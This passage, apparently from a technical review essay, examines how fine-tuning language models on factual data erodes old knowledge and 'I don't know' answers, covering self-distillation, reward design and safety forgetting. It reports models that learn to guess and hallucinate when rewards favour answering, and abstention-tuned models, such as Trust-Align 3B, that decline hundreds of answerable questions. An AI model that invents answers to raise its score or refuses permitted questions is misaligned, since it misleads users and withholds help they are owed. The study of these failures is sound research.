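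The losses in the invented-place experiments look more like the slow kind. In the main runs, old and new places shared the same list of countries, so there was no separate region of answers for a common shift to favour. The old places' internal vectors also moved relative to one another, rather than only shifting together. Kaplan and colleagues nevertheless allow that some of the lost facts may still be in the network but no longer retrievable.

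### Self-distillation

If old facts suffer because the scores of competing answers move, then holding those scores in place should protect them. Kaplan and colleagues do this with self-distillation, which trains a model to stay close to the outputs of an earlier copy of itself. They save a copy after the first pass over the data and freeze it as the teacher. From then on, the loss is

L = L_SFT + λ · τ² · KL(teacher ‖ model)

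where the KL divergence is an average over the tokens of the answer. The temperature τ divides the scores before they become probabilities, so values below 1 give the likeliest answers more weight. The default settings were λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

The results depended on when the teacher was copied. With the untrained base model as teacher, the new facts took much longer to learn and held-out accuracy was the lowest in the comparison, probably because this teacher had not yet learned the question format. Teachers copied later had already begun to lose old facts. A larger λ protected old facts better but slowed the learning of new ones.

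The next table gives final accuracy (%) for the set of 8,000 questions. Each method that limits changes to the weights uses the best setting the researchers found, except self-distillation, which uses its default settings.

| Training method | Held-out known facts | Unknown training facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Penalty on distance from an earlier copy's weights | 80.9 | 94.9 |
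| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |
| SFT of the attention layers only | 93.1 | 1.0 |
| SFT on known facts only | 95.8 | – |

Self-distillation cut the loss from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On the two larger models, it prevented about 80 per cent of the loss.

The methods that restrict the weights recovered at most five points. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero, and elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to the weights that seem most important for old knowledge. Strengthening this second penalty raised held-out accuracy to 86.9 per cent, but the model then learned only 44 per cent of the new facts. According to the associative-memory account, this is because the size of ΔW depends on the new fact's key and answer but not on the key of any old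 fact, so limiting its size restrains harmless changes as much as harmful ones. A penalty on the outputs acts on the scores of competing answers, where the damage occurs.

The penalty protects held-out facts even though it applies only to questions in the training data. Kaplan and colleagues reason that held-out subjects have similar keys to training subjects, so the protection spreads to them in the same way as the damage.

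Two further experiments support this explanation. In training on 10,000 name-like places, the researchers limited the penalty to the 76 tokens to which the teacher gave the highest probability at each position, about 0.05 per cent of the vocabulary. The loss was about 3 points, as with the full penalty. When they used 76 random tokens instead, the loss was about 10 points, the same as with no penalty.

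Training also turned the model's internal vectors for the old places. Ordinary SFT moved them by about 5 per cent in the first pass, as the model learned the task, both on identifiers and on name-like places. The figure then stayed at 5 per cent for the identifiers but rose to 11 per cent for the name-like places. With self-distillation, it stayed near 5 per cent even for name-like places.

Other methods use a model's own outputs similarly. Marek and colleagues had models generate text before fine-tuning and used it in place of the original training data, which nearly eliminated forgetting when the model had spare capacity. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is the same model with a worked demonstration in its prompt. That method mainly teaches new skills and knowledge from demonstrations, while the frozen copy in Kaplan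 and colleagues' method is meant to preserve what the model already knew.

### Training only the attention layers

A developer may want the model to learn a style of answering from the examples but none of their facts. For this case, Kaplan and colleagues froze the feed-forward layers, which hold much of a transformer's factual knowledge, and trained only the attention layers. The model learned the task, answering 94.6 per cent of the known training questions correctly, but it learned only 1 per cent of the unknown facts. Its accuracy on held-out facts did not fall.

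Training only the feed-forward layers had the opposite result. The model learned 94 per cent of the unknown facts and lost as much held-out accuracy as in full fine-tuning. Training parts of those layers gave results in between. With one part, the model learned 9 per cent of the unknown facts and ended with 91.8 per cent held-out accuracy, and with another it learned 24 per cent and ended with 88.3 per cent. The loss tracked how much the model learned more closely than which layers were trained, so freezing layers seems to help only because it stops the model from learning new facts.

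One passage in the paper claims that training the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting, and that training must be limited to a single matrix within the block. The paper's table contradicts this. It reports 93.1 per cent for the whole block and 90.1 to 92.7 per cent for single matrices.

Pletenev and colleagues applied LoRA only to the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 Instruct. That was a sensible choice for adding facts, but on this evidence it was also the choice most likely to disturb old facts.

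### The Alpaca test

Lists of questions about countries are unusual training data, so Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers. A larger model turned the facts in these examples into test questions. Of the questions held out for testing, 229 concerned facts that Qwen could already recall reliably.

The base model answered 82.1 per cent of them correctly. With ordinary SFT, accuracy rose to 86.9 per cent after three passes and fell to 79.5 after five. It ended at 85.2 per cent with self-distillation and 86.0 with attention-only training. The researchers measured all three losses from the peak of 86.9, which gives 7.4, 1.7 and 0.9 points.

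Ordinary SFT lost only 2.6 points, or six questions, compared with the model before fine-tuning, and the other two methods gained a few. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be partly luck, so measuring from it exaggerates any fall. The final 13-question gap between ordinary SFT and self-distillation is better evidence that self-distillation helps, but it comes from one small test.

Self-distillation did not noticeably reduce the quality of the answers. Another language model preferred the self-distilled model's answers to Alpaca's in 52.3 per cent of 200 comparisons, against 50.5 per cent for ordinary SFT and 47.2 per cent for attention-only training. The base model's score, about 39 per cent, varied by a point or so between runs, so the lower score for attention-only training may reflect a small loss of quality.

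### Refusals and misconceptions

These experiments count a fact as lost when the model wrongly answers a question it could answer before. They include no questions where the model should admit ignorance, and none about popular misconceptions. Interference could make the model more likely to repeat a misconception if the training data covered similar subjects, but this is conjecture. The results don't rule out a behavioural cause for the loss of abstention or of resistance to misconceptions.

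Training Llama 3.1 Instruct on only ten facts ended its refusals and caused most of its loss on TruthfulQA, which is some reason to suspect a cause other than interference between similar facts. Little interference can build up among ten facts, although the high learning rate would have magnified the effect of each. Training on facts the model already knew could also lower its truthfulness score, although in the associative-memory account such facts hardly change the memory.

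Self-distillation could preserve the wrong behaviour. In the main experiment, the researchers froze the teacher after about 500 weight updates, but Llama, trained at a much higher learning rate, stopped refusing within about ten. If an instruct model has stopped admitting ignorance by the end of the first pass, a teacher saved at that point will train it to keep guessing. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, by Kim, Luo and colleagues, found a related problem in mathematics, where a different form of self-distillation suppressed expressions of uncertainty and made the models' reasoning worse.

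A teacher model saved before fine-tuning would still refuse the questions the original model refused. Using such a teacher worked badly for Qwen, which had to learn the question format first, but it might work better for an instruct model, which can already answer questions. A test of this would need to count refusals as well as correct answers.

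## How training on answers removes "I don't know"

A model can stop saying "I don't know" without forgetting any facts. If every question in the training data comes with an answer, training may teach the model to answer every question, even when it lacks the relevant knowledge. This behavioural explanation applies most directly to the loss of "I don't know" responses, which interference between similar facts doesn't explain well.

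The best-known explanation comes from Schulman (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a recorded talk about why chat models make things up. As The Decoder reported, he compared a language model to a graph of facts from its pretraining data, and fine-tuning to learning a function that turns the graph into replies. If the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of Star Wars, and the answer is already in the graph, the model learns to output a fact it has. If the data also include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and "Solo" isn't in the graph, the model learns to answer without having the fact. Both training answers are correct, and the people who wrote them usually can't tell the two cases apart because they don't know which facts are in the graph.

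Goldberg (2023) extended this argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. When a model is trained on a question whose answer it doesn't know, it may memorize that one pair, which is harmless but of little use for other questions. Or it may learn more generally to produce something that looks like an answer. Goldberg applied this only to questions that a model must answer from memory. Summarizing a supplied text doesn't raise the problem, since everything the model needs is in the prompt.

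One good objection from readers of Goldberg's post is that Schulman's account seems to assume that fine-tuning doesn't change the stored facts. Training that changes all the weights also stores the new fact, so the model will get the Han Solo question right next time, and nobody claims that pretraining teaches a model to lie. That is correct for the training question, but the argument is about the next question the model can't answer. Gekhman and colleagues also found that models learn unknown facts slowly, so for much of the training the model practises answering questions whose answers it hasn't yet stored.

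The second objection is that OpenAI's results seem to contradict the argument. In the InstructGPT experiments, the SFT model invented less information than either GPT-3 or the models trained with RLHF. However, those figures come from tasks with a supplied text, which Goldberg's argument does not cover. Another reader also pointed out that the SFT model beat InstructGPT only at the largest size. On TruthfulQA, which has no supplied text, the SFT model gave far more uninformative answers than GPT-3, so SFT on varied demonstrations leaves room for hedging. Testing the behavioural account requires data that pair every question with a short factual answer.

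### When answering pays

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a false answer earns −1. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Answering therefore pays only if p is greater than one half. With other rewards, r for a correct answer, a for abstaining and f for a false answer, the threshold becomes

p > (a − f) / (r − f)

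Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It has a 90 per cent chance of being right on each of 60 of them and a 10 per cent chance on each of the other 40.

| Policy | Correct | False | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 58 | 42 | 0 | 16 |
| Decline the 40 hard questions | 54 | 6 | 40 | 48 |

If fine-tuning moves a model from the second policy to the first, its accuracy rises from 54 to 58 per cent and its truthfulness falls from 94 to 58 per cent, although its knowledge hasn't changed.

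Of the 40 extra answers, 4 are correct and 36 are false, so declining scores better unless the penalty for a false answer is less than one ninth of the credit for a correct one. Ordinary trivia benchmarks don't penalize false answers, so they favour guessing.

The better policy requires the model to recognise which questions are hard. Schulman thought language models can do this, at least for simple questions. In his view, SFT can teach a model to express uncertainty, but reinforcement learning has to teach it when to do so. He also saw a weakness in the reward models OpenAI used at the time, which learned from rankings. A ranking shows which answer is better but not by how much, and the confidence threshold for answering depends on the size of the gaps. If people always rank a correct answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above a false answer, the rewards can still put the threshold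 anywhere between 0 and 1.

### The answer a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what a fine-tuned model does when it doesn't know. They reasoned that a model can't easily fit each unfamiliar training example separately. It can still reduce its total loss on these examples by responding to all unfamiliar questions in the same well-chosen way. They call this response an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

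P_unf = argmin Σ L(P(y), sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples. L is the loss, sᵢ is the target answer or reward function of the i-th example, and P(y) is a distribution over replies that is the same for every question. The argmin is the distribution that makes the sum smallest.

In SFT, a model that can't tell which answer is correct minimizes its loss by giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. Suppose a test has options A to D, and the correct answers to the unfamiliar questions are half B and half C. A model that gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each has an average loss of 0.69 on these questions, compared with 1.39 if it gives all four options equal probability.

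Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 7B on MMLU and on TriviaQA. They first measured how familiar each question was by prompting the base model with a few solved examples followed by the question. For MMLU they used the loss on the correct letter, and for TriviaQA the number of wrong answers among 12 samples.

One experiment compared two models fine-tuned on different versions of the MMLU training data. In the first version, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. The second differed only in the unfamiliar questions, whose answers were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second towards 50% each for B and C. The unfamiliar training examples must therefore have determined how the models answered unfamiliar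 questions.

The TriviaQA experiment is closer to ordinary trivia fine-tuning. The researchers compared three sets of training answers:

- With the correct answer to every question, the model gave more and more false answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions, the model still answered most familiar test questions correctly, and it increasingly said "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones.
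- With the same number of "I don't know" answers, but no longer reserved for unfamiliar questions, the model's use of the phrase did not depend on how familiar the test question was.

The second and third models saw the same number of refusals, so the number of refusals doesn't determine whether a model learns to abstain when it should. The refusals have to be paired with questions the model can't answer. This may also explain why 302 refusals had so little effect in Becker and colleagues' experiment when the other training answers contained facts the model didn't know. Those answers gave the model another way to respond when it didn't know the answer.

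Reinforcement learning followed the same pattern. Kang and colleagues used PPO with two sets of rewards, both of which gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a false one. The first set also gave −3 for abstaining, so the model should always guess. The second gave 0 for abstaining, so the model should guess only when its chance of being right is above 0.6. A random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As the questions became less familiar, the models trained with the first set guessed more, and those trained with the second abstained more.

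Reward models also guess when they are given unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues trained some to predict whether an answer was correct, with 1 for correct and 0 for false. When all the unfamiliar examples in the training data were correct, the reward models' predictions drifted towards 1 on unfamiliar test examples, including false ones. When all were false, the predictions drifted towards 0. RLHF with a reward model of the first kind would encourage a model to invent details about obscure subjects. In experiments on biographies and plot summaries, the researchers found that rewards that were too high did more harm than rewards that were too low. Training with reward models designed to avoid overestimates produced factual text more reliably than SFT or RLHF with ordinary reward models. RLHF therefore partly determines how often a chat model admits ignorance, and so how much of that habit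 later training can remove.

The experiments show that SFT on answers alone teaches a model to guess on unfamiliar questions. They started from a base model, so they don't show that SFT erases a habit of abstaining learned in earlier RLHF. Learning to guess also doesn't explain why a model would forget what it knows well. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* found better evidence for interference as the cause of that forgetting.

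### Removing and restoring abstention in Llama 3.1

The experiments in *TruthRL* start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already declines some questions. This is also the model that stopped refusing after training on ten new facts. The researchers compared several kinds of further training by testing each resulting model on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and three other question sets, both from memory and with retrieved documents.

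Ordinary SFT trained the model on the correct answer to every question. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trained it on its own written reasoning, kept only when it ended in the correct answer, or in "I don't know" for questions the model never got right. For those questions, R-Tuning used a plain "I don't know" as the answer. RLKF (reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback) is an earlier method for teaching a model to decline questions beyond its knowledge. The last two rows show reinforcement learning, one with a reward for correctness alone and the other with the three rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

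The table gives the results on CRAG from memory, in per cent. Abstention is what remains after subtracting the other two figures from 100.

| Method | Accuracy | Hallucination | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| SFT | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0.0 |
| RFT | 40.4 | 48.1 | 11.5 |
| R-Tuning | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 |
| RLHF | 36.7 | 35.3 | 28.0 |
| RLKF | 32.2 | 32.8 | 35.0 |
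| Reward for correctness alone | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| Three-valued reward | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

SFT eliminated abstention and raised hallucination by 26.6 points. Of those points, 15.4 came from lost abstentions and 11.2 from lower accuracy, so the behavioural account explains a little more than half of the extra false answers. RFT kept accuracy at 40.4 per cent, which suggests that some of the harm from SFT came from training the model on answers without reasoning.

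With retrieved documents, SFT produced the same trade-off as in the invented example. Accuracy rose from 48.8 to 50.7 per cent, abstention fell from 7.7 per cent to zero, and hallucination rose from 43.5 to 49.3 per cent.

The same trade-off is clearer when the reward depends only on correctness, with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". As I recall, the model trained this way had the highest accuracy in the table, 2.7 points above the original, but its hallucination rate rose by 12.7 points. The three-valued reward lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and hallucination by 28.2.

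In the RLHF row, abstention nearly doubled on one set of questions. But averaged over the four benchmarks, RLHF raised hallucination from 53.1 to 57.8 per cent and lowered accuracy from 32.1 to 20.7 per cent. A model that abstains more often on one set of questions isn't necessarily more truthful in general.

### How the rewards act on a group of replies

The two reward schemes differ in how they treat "I don't know" when the model gets a question wrong. *TruthRL* uses an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of replies to the same question. Each reply i gets an advantage

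Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If the reward depends only on correctness, "I don't know" and a false answer both earn −1. In a group with only these two replies, each has an advantage of zero, so the model doesn't learn to prefer abstaining to answering falsely. If the group also contains a correct reply, "I don't know" scores below the average and becomes less likely. Training therefore reduces abstention in some groups and never increases it. In the experiment, abstention quickly fell to almost nothing.

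With the three-valued reward, "I don't know" earns 0, so, following the one-half rule, it has a positive advantage when false replies outnumber correct ones and make the group's average negative. In a group with one correct reply, one abstention and two false replies, the abstention has an advantage of 0.30, compared with 1.51 for the correct reply and −0.90 for each false one. With two correct replies, one abstention and one false reply, the abstention's advantage is −0.30. The model doesn't need labels for which questions it knows, because its own replies show how often it gets each one right.

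But reinforcement learning can reinforce "I don't know" only if the model says it at least occasionally. Goldberg anticipated this problem and suggested some SFT on "I don't know" answers first. If ordinary trivia fine-tuning has already eliminated a model's refusals, the three-valued reward alone may not bring them back.

Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer doesn't restore the "I don't know" answers either. With the original Llama model, taking more samples reduced hallucination and increased both accuracy and abstention, so its replies contained useful information about its uncertainty. After SFT or reinforcement learning for correctness alone, abstention stayed close to zero however many samples the researchers took. With many samples, these models could hallucinate more than the original.

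Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved similarly. When it answered CRAG questions from memory, SFT lowered its abstention rate from 21.3 per cent to zero and raised its hallucination rate from 48.1 to 75.7 per cent. Both models are small, and both had already been trained as assistants before the comparisons began, so the results don't show how much of the original abstention came from RLHF.

### The price of teaching a model to decline

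R-Tuning applies roughly the remedy that Kang and colleagues tested, but to models that are already assistants. Llama's hallucination rate on CRAG was 39.5 per cent after R-Tuning, compared with 71.1 after ordinary SFT, but its accuracy was more than 14 points below the original model's. The Qwen model became much too cautious. On average across the four benchmarks, it declined about 79 per cent of questions, and its accuracy fell from 22.7 to 9.8 per cent.

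Deciding which questions should get the answer "I don't know" is part of the difficulty. For the R-Tuning comparison, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the label to "I don't know" only if all of them were wrong. A question the model got right once in 256 attempts kept its factual answer, although declining would be better under the one-half rule. SFT can therefore still train a model to guess on questions it almost always gets wrong.

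The labels also fit only one model. *KARL* (2026), a paper on using reinforcement learning to teach abstention, points out that each model has different gaps in its knowledge, so developers have to question each one extensively before labeling its training data. Copying another model's answers makes the problem worse. Goldberg argued that a model trained to reproduce GPT's answers would learn to make up an answer when GPT knew the answer and it didn't. It might also learn to decline questions it could have answered, because GPT had declined them.

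*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) shows the loss of correct answers from over-refusal by splitting the test questions according to whether the original model answered them correctly. The fine-tuned model should still correctly answer the questions the original got right and abstain on those it got wrong. A high overall abstention rate can come from either group.

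*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests for this problem with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. Models had access to a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki, which supports answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 concern later additions to the game. One of these is how much protection copper horse armour gives. The answer is 4 points, but the old wiki doesn't mention the item. Llama 3.3 70B, without access to the wiki, answered 8 points. Qwen3 32B denied that the item existed. Neither response counts as a correct abstention, which requires the model to acknowledge that it lacks the information.

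Fine-tuning for abstention greatly increased correct refusals. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct abstained correctly on 35.7 per cent of the unanswerable questions, while Trust-Align 3B, which was trained to refuse when the documents don't support an answer, did so on 89.3 per cent. But Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6 per cent of the 700 answerable questions and declined the other 395 or so. The search system failed to retrieve the right passage for only about 63 of the 700, so the model declined more than 330 questions with the relevant passage in its prompt.

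Thakur and colleagues also tested a larger version of Trust-Align and another model trained to abstain, and found the same trade-off. The three fine-tuned models were at or close to the best balance between abstaining and answering achieved by the 40 other combinations of model and settings, but none clearly improved on it. Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained correctly almost as often as Trust-Align 3B (87.7 per cent) and still attempted 78.7 per cent of the answerable questions. It has advantages that a small model can't easily match, so the comparison is weak evidence about the training method. But it does show that a model can abstain correctly at a high rate without refusing most of the questions it could answer.

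These results all depend on retrieved documents. Without the documents, the 40 combinations acknowledged missing knowledge on only 17.1 per cent of the unanswerable questions on average. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4.1 mini to 56.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The questions are about a single game, and the prompt didn't warn the models that the game might contain new items, so the rates may differ elsewhere. But a developer who fine-tunes a model on trivia can't assume that it often said "I don't know" before the training.

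## Whether later training returns a model to its state before RLHF

In the strongest sense of "undo", trivia fine-tuning moves a chat model back towards its base model, so that it answers as if RLHF had never happened. A model can also lose what RLHF taught it by starting to behave in a new way, unlike either the base model or the chat model. Its truthfulness score may be the same in both cases, but a developer can predict the new mistakes by looking at the base model only in the first case.

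### Safety training and task training in either order

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024), Ung, Sun and colleagues at Meta tested whether a model loses safety training more easily than task skills. They fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 7B on a skill task and a safety task, one after the other, in both orders. They used only SFT and measured safety, not truthfulness.

The skill tasks were ARC (school science questions with four options), CommonsenseQA (everyday questions with five options) and CommonsenseQA 2.0 (yes-or-no questions). In the safety task ToxiGenQA, the model labels statements about demographic groups as toxic or not toxic. BBQ consists of questions that invite a stereotype, and SaFeRDialogues is used to train the model to respond gracefully when someone objects to an offensive remark. Most of the training sets had about 2,200 examples.

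Forgetting is the accuracy on the first task, A, before training on the second task, B, minus the accuracy on A afterwards:

forgetting = Acc_A(θ_A) − Acc_A(θ_AB)

Here θ_A is the model after the first task and θ_AB is the model after both. The table gives the results in percentage points, averaged over three runs. A negative number means the model improved.

| Skill task | Safety task | Skill lost after safety training | Safety lost after skill training |
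|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | ToxiGenQA | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| ARC | BBQ | 1.0 | 43.5 |
| ARC | SaFeRDialogues | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | ToxiGenQA | −0.1 | 4.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | BBQ | 16.9 | 46.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | SaFeRDialogues | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ToxiGenQA | 9.3 | 38.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | BBQ | 7.4 | 13.5 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | SaFeRDialogues | −1.0 | 4.4 |

The model lost more safety than skill in all nine pairs, with average drops of 18 and 4 points. The largest losses came when the two tasks had similar answer formats. Scores on ToxiGenQA, which has two possible answers, fell most after training on the yes-or-no task, and scores on BBQ, which has lettered options, fell most after training on the two tasks with lettered options. Training on the new task may have overwritten how the model had learned to choose between the same kinds of answer.

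BBQ is the most relevant of these tasks to truthfulness, because in half of its training questions the context doesn't settle the answer and the right choice is an option such as "Can't answer". Every question in ARC and CommonsenseQA has an answer. Accuracy on BBQ fell from about 98 per cent to 55 per cent after training on ARC, and to 51 per cent after training on CommonsenseQA. Ung and colleagues note that the model generally did much worse on the ambiguous questions than on the clear ones. If half of the test questions are also ambiguous, a model that got every clear question right and never chose "Can't answer" would score 50 per cent. These losses may therefore be another case in which training a model on answers stops it from abstaining.

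The paper's explanation for the difference between safety and skill is the shape of the loss around the weights that the first task produced. Near a minimum, the change in the first task's loss L_A is approximately

ΔL_A ≈ ½ · Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ½ · ρ(H) · ‖Δθ‖²

where Δθ is the change in the weights during the second task, H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_A, and ρ(H) is its largest eigenvalue, which measures how steeply the loss can rise. ToxiGenQA and BBQ had much steeper minima than the skill tasks, and SaFeRDialogues, which the model forgot least of the safety tasks, did not. Steepness explained 85 per cent of the variation in average forgetting, but there were only six tasks.

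If this explanation is right, the loss of safety is poor evidence that the model has returned to the base model. The limit depends on how far the weights move, and moving them equally far in a different direction could do as much damage. The table of results also has no scores for Llama 2 before the first task, so it can't show whether the model went back to those scores.

A third round of training with 5 per cent of the original safety data, or about 110 examples, nearly restored the model's safety scores. This might mean that the safety training had survived in a hidden form, or only that the tasks are easy to learn. Training the original base model on the same 110 examples would help distinguish these explanations.

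### The claimed pull towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to pull them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

In their argument, a language model is a program for compressing data. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p, so text that the model predicts well needs few bits. The pretraining loss is this code length in different units, so training a model is the same as improving its compression.

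Suppose that one model has to compress a huge pretraining set D₁, a much smaller alignment set D₂ and an even smaller set D₃ from later fine-tuning. Since the model can't represent everything perfectly, it does best overall by favouring the largest set. Ji and colleagues write γ₁ and γ₂ for the normalized compression rates on the first two sets, and derive

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where k = |D₁|/|D₂| is very large and l = |D₃|/|D₂| is very small. The symbol Θ means that the two sides grow in proportion, up to a constant. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the alignment set, adding fine-tuning data should change compression of the alignment set on the order of 10,000 times as fast. The researchers compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring much further.

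The theorem supports the claim less strongly than it seems to, because it describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, in proportion to their size. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model trains it only on the new data, and the experiments with Llama 2 showed that the order of training matters a great deal. The proof also assumes that the data follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, an assumption the researchers call the main limitation of their theory.

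The paper's signs are also inconsistent. It defines the normalized rate as a constant minus the ordinary compression rate, and a lower ordinary rate means better compression, so a rise in the normalized rate should mean that compression has improved. Under the theorem, both normalized rates rise as fine-tuning data are added, but the paper describes this as a decline in performance.

The experiments don't depend on the theorem. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned three Llama base models on Alpaca, TruthfulQA or safety data and saved three copies of each during training. They then trained later copies on answers written by earlier ones, and earlier copies on answers written by later ones. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when the later copy was trained on the earlier copy's answers. With TruthfulQA and Llama 3 8B, the loss was 0.239 when the third copy was trained on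 the first copy's answers and 0.290 in the other direction. Some differences were tiny, and the smallest was between 0.1719 and 0.1721. The two directions also use different texts, so the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict.

The second experiment tested what the paper calls rebound. The researchers trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe conversations. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models being close to the pretraining distribution by then. The effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data, and it also appeared when the negative data came first.

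The experiment scored the mood or safety of the model's output but did not measure how close that output was to the base model's. A model trained on negative reviews will write fewer positive ones even if it has no tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour. A slower decline could also mean that the model had already learned most of what the negative examples could teach it. Trivia also differs from the experiment's training data because it is not the opposite of anything RLHF taught.

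### How far the model moves

The amount a model forgets may depend mainly on how much fine-tuning changes it. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on new tasks in mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. It measured forgetting on six older benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept their old abilities almost unchanged, while those trained with SFT lost a substantial part. The results combine the benchmarks, so they don't show how much truthfulness the models lost.

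The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the outputs of the model before and after fine-tuning, measured on the new task:

KL(old ‖ new) = Σ old(y) · log(old(y) / new(y))

The sum runs over the possible replies y, and the result is averaged over the prompts. In the language models, a curve based on this number explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. In a small network trained on images, it explained 96 per cent, while the size of the change in the weights explained 34 to 58 per cent. This fits the finding that a penalty on outputs protects old facts better than a penalty on weights.

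An invented example shows why SFT can move a model further when both methods reach the same accuracy. The table gives the probability, in per cent, of each reply when a model is asked for the capital of Australia.

| Reply | Before | After reinforcing its own correct replies | After copying "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 60 | 72 | 1 |
| Canberra, though many people think it's Sydney | 15 | 18 | 1 |
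| Canberra | 5 | 6 | 94 |
| Sydney | 20 | 4 | 4 |

Both trained models are right 96 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of each correct reply in proportion to its earlier value, which gives a KL divergence of 0.18. SFT made the model copy a reply it had rarely used, which gives a KL divergence of 3.04, about 17 times as large. SFT also nearly eliminated the reply that corrects a popular misconception, although the training answer was true.

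Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea directly on the image network, which had to tell even digits from odd ones and could give any even label for an even digit. They calculated which correct labels would change the network least and used those for SFT. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT can therefore cause little forgetting if its answers are close to what the model would have produced anyway. In the chemistry task, the advantage of reinforcement learning came from training on the model's own replies (called on-policy training), and penalizing wrong replies made little difference.

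Reinforcement learning is little help to a developer who wants to teach new facts, because if the model almost never gives the right answer, training has almost nothing to reinforce. Any method that teaches the answer has to change the output a lot. A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its truthfulness. On one benchmark, both SFT and reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness removed all of Llama 3.1 Instruct's abstentions.

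These language experiments started from an instruct model, which the paper calls the base model. The KL divergence therefore measures how far the model has moved from its instruct version, not whether it has moved towards the version before assistant training. The researchers also say they can't explain why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

### Using the earlier model as a teacher

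Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) reports an attempt to restore behaviour that later training had damaged. The lab trained Qwen3-8B, which had already been through assistant training, on the company's internal documents. It tested the model's knowledge of those documents and used the IF-eval benchmark to test how well the model followed instructions.

| Model | Company knowledge, % | IF-eval, % |
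|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| After training on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat data | 36 | 79 |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41 | 83 |

Training on documents alone lowered the model's IF-eval score by 40 points. Mixing in chat data, made up of Qwen3-8B's own replies to a broad set of prompts, prevented most of the loss, but no mixture preserved the original score. Using LoRA did not prevent the loss either, and it made the model learn less about the company.

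In the last step, the 70/30 model wrote replies to the chat prompts, and the original Qwen3-8B acted as its teacher. The reward for each token x was

r(x) = log p_teacher(x) − log p_student(x)

The reward is negative when the student gives a token a higher probability than the teacher does. For example, if the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher 0.01, the reward is −3.9. Training lowers the probability of such tokens until the student's replies resemble the teacher's. Unlike self-distillation from a frozen snapshot, this repair came after the model had learned the new facts, and it used no company documents.

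Distillation recovered four of the six points that the 70/30 model had lost on IF-eval. The model's score on company knowledge also rose, from 36 to 41 per cent, so some of that knowledge was probably already in the model but missing from its answers. The table doesn't show whether distillation can repair a 40-point loss, because it doesn't include distillation after training on documents alone.

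The teacher supplied the missing behaviour, so the recovery doesn't prove that the student still had it in some hidden form. The experiment also didn't measure truthfulness. If the original model admits ignorance, the same method might restore that habit after trivia fine-tuning, but only if the prompts include questions that model would decline. It might also teach the student to decline questions it has just learned to answer.

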